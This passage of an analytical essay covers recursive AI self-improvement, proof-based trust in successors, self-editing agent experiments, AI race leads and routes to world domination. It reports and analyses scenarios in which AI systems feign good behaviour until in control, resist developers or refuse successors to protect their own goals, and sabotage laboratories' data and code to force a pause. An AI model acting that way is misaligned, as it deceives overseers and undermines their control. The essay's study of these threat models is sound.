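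This may require a minimum level of ability. Hall quotes von Neumann, who believed that machines below a critical level of complexity build worse and worse machines. Above that level, each machine can build others more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive.

An earlier essay, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), argues that an AI would do badly if it worked alone on improving itself. Hall estimated that about 30,000 people were working to improve AI, so a single human-level AI would add almost nothing to their progress. It would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. Even if it learned to design chips, it would still be better off buying them from the chip companies, which would be improving too.

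Hall then imagined that 30,000 of these AIs took over all the research and used the researchers' salaries to rent computers. With cheaper hardware and better software, he estimated, they could do the work of about 5 billion people after ten years. He considered this an upper limit, but it would still be an intelligence explosion, in a community of AIs rather than a single one.

Hall's comparison may explain why self-enhancement seems strange, since people have little experience of it. But that inexperience is due to human biology. Scientists can't edit their own brains or copy an insight directly into a colleague's, while an AI with the right access can change its own weights. Hall's economic argument also assumes that others will sell the AI their discoveries, which they may refuse to do if they are racing it for control of the world. Still, a system can improve for centuries without any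 of its members becoming much smarter, as science has.

### Why proof is not enough to trust a successor

An AI that can design a more capable successor still has to decide whether to hand over control. It can't base this decision on predicting everything the successor will do, because that would require being as capable as the successor, in the same way that anyone who could predict every move of a better chess player would already play as well as that player.

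The strictest approach is to demand a proof, as the Gödel machine does. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described this theoretical program in 2003. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite increases its expected utility, meaning how much of its goal it can expect to achieve on average.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this harder than it sounds. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □*P* mean "there is a proof of *P* in *T*". Löb's theorem is:

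If *T* proves (□*P* → *P*), then *T* proves *P*.

In words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can already prove *P*, although anyone who trusts *T* would accept that sentence for every *P*. For example, let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. If *T* could prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

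In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an AI that acts only on proofs. Suppose that the AI has a goal *G*, and takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action leads to *G*. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs. To approve the design, it has to reason like this about any action *b*:

1. If the successor does *b*, there is a proof that *b* leads to *G*.
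2. If there is a proof that *b* leads to *G*, then *b* leads to *G*.
3. Therefore, if the successor does *b*, it leads to *G*.

The AI can prove step 1 by examining the successor's design. But step 2 has the form □*P* → *P*, so by Löb's theorem the AI can prove it only for actions that *T* already proves to be good. The AI could find those proofs itself, one action at a time, but then it would not need a successor that is better at finding them.

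Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent that can approve a successor like itself a "tiling" agent, because the same pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. One way around the obstacle is for each AI to use a stronger formal system than its successor, since a system can safely include the assumption that a certain weaker system is always right. But the systems then get weaker with every generation, and in the simplest version there is eventually no weaker system left to use. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this and other partial solutions in 2015, and none was fully satisfactory.

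An AI faces the same obstacle whether it rewrites its own code or builds a separate successor, because it has to prove the same thing in both cases. Even an AI that just keeps running overnight has this problem, because tomorrow it will act on proofs it hasn't found yet. If an AI can't trust itself to keep running until tomorrow, the standard of trust is probably too strict.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is less strict. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It learns to expect that its later probabilities will be reliable, and comes to assign a high probability to there being no contradiction among proofs up to some enormous length. This doesn't violate Löb's theorem, because assigning a statement a high probability is different from proving it. However, the known algorithm is far too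 slow to use. It also produces only beliefs, while an AI considering a successor has to decide what to do.

People who build AI systems rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI will be beneficial. For example, a new tool might help one coding agent and confuse another. Engineers in other fields also test things they can't prove, such as the safety of a new aircraft engine. But a very capable successor, unlike an engine, might know it is being tested and could behave well until it had control. So Löb's theorem doesn't prevent AIs from improving AIs, but an AI that cares what happens afterwards has reason to be careful.

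### Why an AI might refuse

The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this reason for caution is strong enough to make self-improvement unlikely. He argues that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons it threatens people. It may have different goals, and it will be better at acquiring resources and defending itself. Salib is replying to the usual argument that AIs will improve themselves because more ability is useful for almost any goal.

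Giving the new AI a copy of the old one's goal might not help. Suppose training rewarded the old AI for each paper clip it made. Trained on the same reward, the new AI would learn to make as many paper clips of its own as possible, so the two would compete for metal. Salib thinks most rewards will be like this, because an AI that got credit for every paper clip in the world would learn very little about making them.

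The AI could instead retrain itself on its existing reward, which would avoid creating a second AI to compete with. But an AI can learn a goal that differs from its reward. Salib mentions an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests and needed to collect a key for each one. During training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers put the AI somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, although half were useless.

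Similarly, an AI rewarded for making paper clips might come to care about bending metal into paper-clip shapes. After more training, it might discover that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to care about that instead. The factory's owner would be pleased, but the AI that cared about bending would consider this a disaster, whether the AI that cares about casting was a separate machine or its own future self.

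The economist Joshua Gans made a related argument in an earlier paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In Gans's model, as Salib describes it, an AI can improve itself only by creating a narrower AI that specializes in accumulating power, and it can't align this new AI with its own goals. The original AI therefore has the same reason to hold back as a person who can't control what they are building. Salib considers both assumptions debatable and tries to make his own argument without them.

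Salib argues that whether an AI will improve itself depends on when it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognize the danger of doing so, and to align the improved version with its current goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align the improved version |
| Recognize, align, improve | Waits until it can do both |
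| Improve, recognize, align | Starts, then stops until it can align the next version |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves without a pause |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

Salib thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely. Most people can understand the danger of hostile machines, very few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. The harder abilities also seem to include the easier ones. An AI that improves itself on purpose has to know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently, which is most of what it needs to recognize the danger. Building a capable AI with the right goals likewise requires the ability to build a capable AI. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance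 to solve alignment before the AIs do.

In some of the other orders, the AI learns to align its successors before it can improve itself. Salib argues that these orders, though they sound dangerous, would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should solve alignment soon too.

An AI might be better at passing on its goals than Salib expects. If it cares about how many paper clips exist, no matter who makes them, a more capable AI with the same goal would help it. Salib acknowledges this case but thinks it is unusual. The AI could also stick to improvements that are unlikely to change its goals, such as faster hardware. Salib agrees that this is fairly safe, but says people would be more likely to notice an AI building a chip factory, and that even a large increase in speed might change what the AI cares about.

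Competition also weakens an AI's reasons to refuse to help build a better model. If it refuses, its developers or their rivals may build one anyway and stop running the old one. Suppose the AI thinks its goals have a 50 per cent chance of prevailing if all progress stops, 30 per cent if it helps to design the next model, and 5 per cent if others design it alone. The AI would prefer everyone to stop, but if it can't make that happen, it should help.

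Salib thinks AIs might be able to bring about a pause in AI progress. There may be only a few AIs that can improve themselves, and they may be able to inspect each other's code, so they could find it easier to agree on a pause than companies and governments do. They might even stop people from making progress by corrupting researchers' data or putting bugs in their code. But the AIs would have to keep sabotaging every laboratory in the world, and any AI that broke the agreement could gain an advantage over the others.

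People currently decide when to train a new model. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, and a model can help whether or not it wants a successor. Models refusing to help has not caused progress to level off. This is only weak evidence against Salib's prediction, which concerns AIs that have their own goals and can choose whether to improve themselves. But an AI's reluctance may have little effect until the AI is powerful enough to resist its developers.

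There is a little direct evidence about what models do when they can choose whether to modify themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six language models the tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt. It could write a new version, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it was finished. The model's assigned goal was to improve itself in some runs and to make itself happier in others, while the remaining runs had no assigned goal.

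Whether a model stopped depended more on which model it was than on the instructions. Two Claude models stopped in all 18 of their runs. GPT-4o stopped in one of nine, and went through 101 rounds in a run that Stroganov had extended. So these models share no tendency to keep improving or to stop. But rewriting a prompt is a small change that doesn't create a rival the model would have reason to fear.

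### Experiments with agents that edit themselves

Other experiments let an AI edit its own code. In most of them, the language model stays the same and the AI changes its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and organizes its work.

An early system called STOP is a program that improves other programs and is then applied to itself. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. This is at least reminiscent of von Neumann's critical level.

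The Darwin Gödel Machine, a well-known later example, begins with one coding agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent looks at records of its own test performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The result is a new agent, which takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

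Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of solving problems in existing software, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents developed more precise editing tools and started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

The improvements also worked with another model. The SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19 per cent and the improved one 59.5 per cent.

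In tests where the original agent did all the editing, so that the editor never improved, progress soon slowed. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest version, because it was harder to recover from a bad change. In the SWE-bench run, the line that led to the best agent included two drops in performance, so a system that kept only the top scorer might never have found it.

What people call self-modification here creates a new agent and keeps the old one in the archive, so the result is a family tree. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that goes further and judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which is closer to literal self-enhancement because it changes its own tools during a task.

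In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that tells an agent what to improve, and the agents can't change it. *Hyperagents* lets the agents edit this step too. The paper tests the new system on designing rewards for training a simulated robot and on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers. The score for robot rewards rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The score for predicting acceptance rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because the first agent didn't give its answers in the right format. When the part that did the editing couldn't change itself, the scores reached only 0.21 and 0.

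Some of the new agents had given themselves a permanent memory and a way of tracking their performance. Agents from these experiments were also good at creating better agents for a different task, which was grading solutions to difficult maths problems, so they had apparently learned something general about how to improve. But Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. The system also did not do significantly better than a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted by hand to the two original tasks.

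A few systems let a model change its own weights. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a language model writes programs that do this. An edit counts only if it improves results on a fixed set of problems that the model never sees while editing, because models that repeatedly train themselves can drift.

| System | What it can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play in Go and chess | The player's weights | The learning algorithm and the rules of the game |
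| STOP | The program that improves programs | The language model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools and way of working | The language model, the tests, and how the system chooses and instructs agents |
| Hyperagents | All of the agent's code, including the part that makes improvements | The language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, how the system chooses agents |
| *Recursive Self-Editing* | The language model's weights | The problems that decide whether to keep an edit |

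In every row, the standard for what counts as better is outside the system's control. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reserves the term "open-ended" for systems that can also change their own criteria for improvement, and warns that nothing then anchors the process. Similarly, a student who marks their own exams can get better grades every year without learning anything.

Results from scaffold editing also call for some caution. *Dalek* cites a finding that, with equal computing budgets, automatic scaffold improvement doesn't consistently beat letting the same model compute more on each task. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports that improvements transfer only partly to tasks the system hasn't seen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that returns must eventually diminish if the system can reach only a fixed set of changes and there is a limit to how good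 the result can be. Frozen weights probably do impose a limit, but an agent that writes new tools can reach changes that weren't available before, so its progress may continue for longer than expected.

An agent with a frozen model is much like Hall's scientists, who get ever better instruments but keep the same brains. Editing its weights is closer to what people imagine when they talk about an AI making itself smarter.

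### When a line of successors is one agent

For software, self-enhancement differs from building a successor mainly in what happens to the old version. An AI can copy itself, improve the copy, test it, give it control of its computers and then delete itself. Or it can edit its own files and restart. Either way, the same improved program ends up running on the same machines. Working on a copy is safer, because a mistake can't destroy the AI that would have to fix it. So if an AI can build a better AI, it can also enhance itself.

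The distinction still matters to an AI whose goals refer to itself. An AI that wants there to be more paper clips has no reason to care whether it becomes a better paper-clip maker or creates one. An AI that wants to make the paper clips itself might accept an upgrade, if it thinks of the upgraded version as itself, but refuse to build its replacement. Similarly, many people would take a pill that made them smarter, but few would agree to die and have someone smarter take over their job.

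A line of successors amounts to one agent if each version has the same goals for the world as the last and takes over its power, while any older versions shut down or work for the new one. The versions don't have to be one continuous mind, just as an army can keep the same aims and weapons for a century even as all its soldiers are replaced. Yudkowsky uses "agency" for smarter-than-human systems partly to include well-coordinated groups.

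Keeping the same goals through many generations requires each change to be very reliable. If each change has a 99.5 per cent chance of preserving the goals, the chance that they survive a hundred changes is only 61 per cent. For them to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, each change would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable.

Stroganov's experiment is mildly encouraging about this. Honesty, clarity and curiosity were common values in the models' prompts and lasted through more than a hundred rewrites, even as the wording changed. But the study measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. The same model wrote every version in a run, so its training could have put the same values back each time. An AI that changes its own weights might not have this protection.

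Even if the goals change, there could still be a singleton. Suppose an AI takes over the world, and its tenth successor has completely different goals. The original AI has failed by its own standards, but the world still has one ruler. If two of its successors disagree and each gains secure control of half the computers, the world is multipolar, even though both descend from the same AI. The number of powers therefore depends less on whether AIs enhance themselves or build successors than on whether older versions and rival branches can keep their own resources.

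## Whether leads grow or shrink: evidence from technology races and current AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote him as one of several prominent people who take the idea seriously. As the earlier model of two projects showed, a small lead can become decisive only if capability doubles in much less time than the lead lasts.

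Predicting a single winner requires knowing how far ahead leading projects usually are and how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research. We now have fairly good measurements of these leads. Estimates of how fast AI will improve are rough, but Yudkowsky and Hanson had no comparable ones in 2008.

### How far ahead leaders have been

In his 2014 book, Bostrom found that the leader in twentieth-century races for technologies such as nuclear weapons and satellites was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The American lead with the atomic bomb lasted just over four years. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed within four months. In 1961 the first American reached space 23 days after the first Soviet cosmonaut, though no American orbited the Earth until the following year.

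These races give some idea of how big a lead to expect at the start of a takeoff. They can't show whether the lead would grow, because an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone design a better bomb.

For current AI, the best record comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that combines over 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to take the lead between then and June 2026. Those 17 models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks.

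The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed hands 17 times, but in some of those changes a company's new model overtook its own older one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024 and o1 then led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Other leads were too small to be meaningful. In the June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each is more than ten points wide.

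The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model to lead Epoch's index in that period was American.

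These lags are hard to convert into differences in ability. The average gap between open and closed models is eight points, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag may understate how far behind the open models are.

Another way to judge a lead is by effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these make effective compute grow 12- to 15-fold a year, doubling every three to three and a half months. The table shows how large an advantage in effective compute various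 leads give at that pace, and how fast it would have to double for each lead to give a 100-fold advantage.

| Lead | Example | Leader's advantage at the current pace | Doubling time for a 100-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | Median time that a model stays on top | 1.4-fold | 7 days |
| 4 months | Closed models over open ones | about 2.4-fold | 18 days |
| 7 months | American models over Chinese ones | 4- to 5-fold | 32 days |
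| 4 years | The American atomic bomb over the Soviet one | 20,000- to 50,000-fold | 7 months |

The table gives only a rough sense of scale, because a model trained with 100 times as much effective compute may not do 100 times as much useful work. At the current pace of AI progress, a company with a four-year lead, like the one the United States had with the bomb, would have well over a 100-fold advantage in effective compute. Actual leads are shorter. For a seven-month lead to give a 100-fold advantage, progress would have to become about three times faster. A four-month lead would require progress to be five times faster, and a seven-week lead 13 times faster.

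### What public releases hide

In a race to automate AI research, the best model each company can use internally matters most, so comparisons of released models can miss the most important leads. Epoch's data list o3 as published in December 2024, but OpenAI didn't release it until April 2025. For those four months, the public ranking understated what OpenAI had. Its rivals may have had unreleased models too, so the real gap could have been larger or smaller than it looked.

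Pauses in training can also change the size of a lead. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks, and in September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that year. If a company with a seven-week lead stops for two weeks while its rivals continue, it loses more than a quarter of that lead. If everyone stops for equally long, the lead measured in time stays the same.

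Delaying a release, by contrast, can make a lead look smaller than it is. OpenAI has reportedly shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. If it can still use the model for research, only its public lead will shrink. Outsiders looking at the index might then conclude that the race was getting closer even though OpenAI's actual lead was growing.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

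By most accounts, AI now does a large and growing share of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's figures relied on ratings by its own models. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues collect other figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding with AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

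It's much less clear how much this has sped up progress. More code doesn't necessarily mean better models, and a company could spend 100 times as much on AI coding because the AI is useful or because it is wasteful. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, but technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain between 1.4 and 2 times. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

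Anthropic said in September that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration, so even a company whose AI leads a quarter of its research may not be progressing twice as fast as before. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

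Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even though the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. In the terms of the earlier model, this requires the returns exponent *p* to be greater than 1. Their test follows an improvement around the loop:

1. Research effort has roughly tripled each year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms. So a doubling of effort seems to produce about one doubling of efficiency.
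2. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again. This works out at a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. If Anthropic's researchers are now four times as productive, each point has added about 9 per cent. They think even this estimate is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

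An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Suppose the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold a year. They also mention a 2026 estimate of tenfold, which includes improvements made after the main training run. The next table varies this rate and keeps their other assumptions, including the 9 per cent gain. The last column gives *p* for algorithmic efficiency if existing algorithms make it neither easier nor harder to find the next improvement.

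| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point | p |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 per cent | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 15 per cent | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 13 per cent | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 7 per cent | 1.18 |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity over the 16 points, *p* falls to about 0.6 even in the last row. A value below 1 is the better guess for now, but the evidence can't rule out a value above 1.

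Two of the paper's authors say much the same in a research note for METR (2026). They list several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

With *p* below 1, the ratio between two otherwise identical projects shrinks over time. In practice, one project may be able to buy more chips than the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which a better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute to build the next, better model. This could widen a company's lead even if its AI contributed nothing to research. But AI companies still get most of their money from investors, who can also back the company in second place, and this weakens the loop.

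### Do the ideas run out?

These calculations describe the loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. In 2025 Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considered what would happen if AI did all of it and the supply of chips stayed fixed. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's central estimate was that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If doubling the effort also doubles the speed of research at first, the central estimate gives a *p* of about 1.17. The top of the range gives 1.7, and the bottom gives a negative *p*, meaning progress slows sharply.

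They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would take less than a year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. According to the first table, progress three times as fast would give the United States a 100-fold advantage over China if it reached this stage seven months earlier and neither country copied the other. Progress ten times as fast would give a company with a four-month lead more than a 100-fold advantage, but a company with a seven-week lead would get less than that. So even on Forethought's figures, one company could pull far ahead of its closest rivals, but this is not the most likely result.

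Thorstad thinks the rapid growth these scenarios require is very unlikely to last. He points out that curves that shoot upwards usually flatten. In a model published in 1960, for instance, world population grew hyperbolically and reached infinity in 2026. The actual population is now about eight billion, and demographers expect it to level off.

His main evidence is that research gets harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 new drug approvals in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries spent over 60 per cent more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971.

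The chip example supports him less than it seems to, because harder research prevents acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than research effort does. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled about four times and the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of transistors, even though research kept getting harder. If chips had designed their own successors, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much research, progress would have accelerated enormously.

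Thorstad doubts that twice as many transistors would mean twice as much research. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that if intelligence had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years.

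This objection is important, but it depends on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so when the rating rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially. Epoch's index has the same problem, since nobody knows whether ten more points make a model slightly more useful or many times more useful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore try to measure how much each point adds to research, which doesn't require a natural unit of intelligence.

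Thorstad has a stronger argument against Bostrom's 18-month example, which assumes that an AI gets easier to improve as it becomes more capable. Bostrom supports this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that the effort behind it was roughly constant. But that effort grew 18-fold, so the history of chips isn't evidence that AI will become easier to improve.

### Chips, experiments and the time it takes to build a model

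Even if good ideas remain, researchers need computers to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10 per cent to the final training runs of its products. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. They could choose better experiments or run smaller ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace compute with researchers by looking at how the companies responded when the prices of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

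Better algorithms may also need more compute to be useful. There is evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than for small ones, at about 1.5-fold. In the extreme case, the amount of compute available would limit how much better algorithms could help. A company with 100 units of compute could double its model's capability by improving its algorithms from 50 to 100, but improving them further to 200 would achieve nothing until it bought more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they might look for different methods.

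Progress could still accelerate temporarily if AI is good at improving only part of the process. For example, code that uses half of a chip's potential can get at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the AI rewriting it is. The leader might gain a few months from this, then get stuck at the same obstacle while others caught up.

If compute is the main constraint, a company's lead depends more on its data centres than on its algorithms. Building data centres takes months or years, so a large lead would be harder to gain quickly. It would also be harder to lose, because a small rival that stole all of the leader's methods still couldn't use them on the same scale.

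The time needed to build each new model limits the leader too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates a number that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to a bigger one in the next generation. But the improvement can't multiply by more than this number in each development cycle, however much effort a laboratory puts in.

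Suppose the number is 2, a cycle takes six months, and one laboratory is 10 per cent more capable than another. On a logarithmic scale, a 100-fold advantage is 48 times as big as a 10 per cent one, so the gap has to double between five and six times to become 100-fold. This takes almost three years, or longer if the number falls as the easier improvements run out, as Burtsev expects. The cycle could be much shorter if the AI mostly improved its own tools, as in the experiments with self-editing agents, because that doesn't require training a new model.

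### Sharing, and the scoring of the 2008 debate

Most estimates of the feedback treat AI development as a single project or assume that each company learns only from itself. Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from each other and shows that the whole field can accelerate even if no laboratory could do so alone.

Suppose two equal laboratories each have a feedback number of 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from the other's. Alone, either would slow down. If both improve by the same amount, each has a combined feedback of 1.1, so their shared progress speeds up. But if one is slightly ahead, the feedback on its lead is only 0.6 minus 0.5, or 0.1, because most of what it learns soon helps its rival too. AI progress therefore accelerates while the gap closes. If they stopped sharing and each had a feedback number of 1.1 from its own work, the gap would grow instead.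 Whether leads grow thus depends on how much a company's own feedback exceeds what its rivals gain from its work, as well as on whether AI progress is accelerating.

Whether leads grow or shrink was one of the main disagreements between Yudkowsky and Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on Foom* scores their predictions on this and some other questions. It takes predictions from their published debate that later events had tested, and asks whose followers would have been more surprised.

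| Question | Who did better |
|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who thought it was hopeless |
| Would AI arrive before brain emulations? | Yudkowsky, who expected it to |
| Could AIs easily exchange what they had learned? | Hanson, who thought they could |
| Would improvements in one AI help other projects? | Hanson, who thought they would |
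| Are algorithms much more important than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it |
| Could a good design make accumulated human knowledge unimportant? | Unclear, perhaps Hanson |

The author concluded that Hanson had probably done slightly better. The result on computing power is particularly relevant to whether there would be a single winner. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. If so, a small group could have gone from nothing to a huge lead without anyone noticing, which is much harder to do with a data centre.

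Several of these judgments are debatable. One commenter was surprised to see Hanson win on exchanging knowledge, since language models can't share what is inside their networks. Another thought that developers mostly retrain their models without reusing anything, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. This second commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear win on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and gave Hanson one on the importance of computing power and of large projects that sell their output.

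Whether rivals can copy each other's methods matters more for leads, and Hanson has the better record on that question. Nearly all of them use the same architecture, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images alike.

But six predictions are a small sample, and the same person chose and judged them all. They also cover a period when people did nearly all the research, and many of those people published it or took it to their next job. Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once an AI makes most of the discoveries. A company with such an AI could keep its discoveries secret more easily than any laboratory could in 2008, and it would have more reason to.

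## Whether a lead in capability becomes control of the world

A company whose lead grew until no rival came close would own an extremely capable program, but it would still have to turn the program's abilities into power over other people. It would have to do this before its rivals caught up or struck back, and before governments intervened to help them.

It would also have to keep control of the program because, as Grace pointed out, copies that answer to different parties aren't one strategic unit. She imagines a developer that sells versions of its AI to many organizations, each adapted to the buyer's goals. Whether the developer could use all the copies for its own ends depends on who can change them. The developer can't take the model back if customers run it on their own computers, but if they use it over the internet, the developer could withdraw or alter it overnight, after thousands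 of organizations had come to depend on it.

### How much power is enough

Even vast superiority doesn't always bring control. In a post on AI races for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have very simple technology and have often used violence to keep outsiders away. He admits that outsiders have little to gain there.

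These examples set the bar too high for a singleton, which only has to prevent threats to its supremacy, not remake every society. The Sentinelese pose no such threat. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale suggests a more practical test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while continuing its own development, and would plausibly be willing to do so. By this test, a weapon that kills nearly everyone might give a decisive strategic advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it.

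Stopping a rival's research is easier than governing its population, but the leader would have to keep it stopped indefinitely. Destroying every foreign data centre would gain the leader perhaps a year or two, and it would then have to inspect or destroy any new ones.

### Four routes to power

The main possible routes to domination are military technology, cyberattack, economic growth and political influence. For each, pimpale asks what physical inputs it requires, who could use it, how long they would need to control the AI, and what could stop them. He expects that the first method to work will be one people can already foresee, because an actor that could win now would take a risk by waiting for a better method. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel.

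New military technology would have to overcome nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon notes that North Korea is quite secure against invasion, despite having 2 per cent of China's population and a minuscule economy. He compares war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent.

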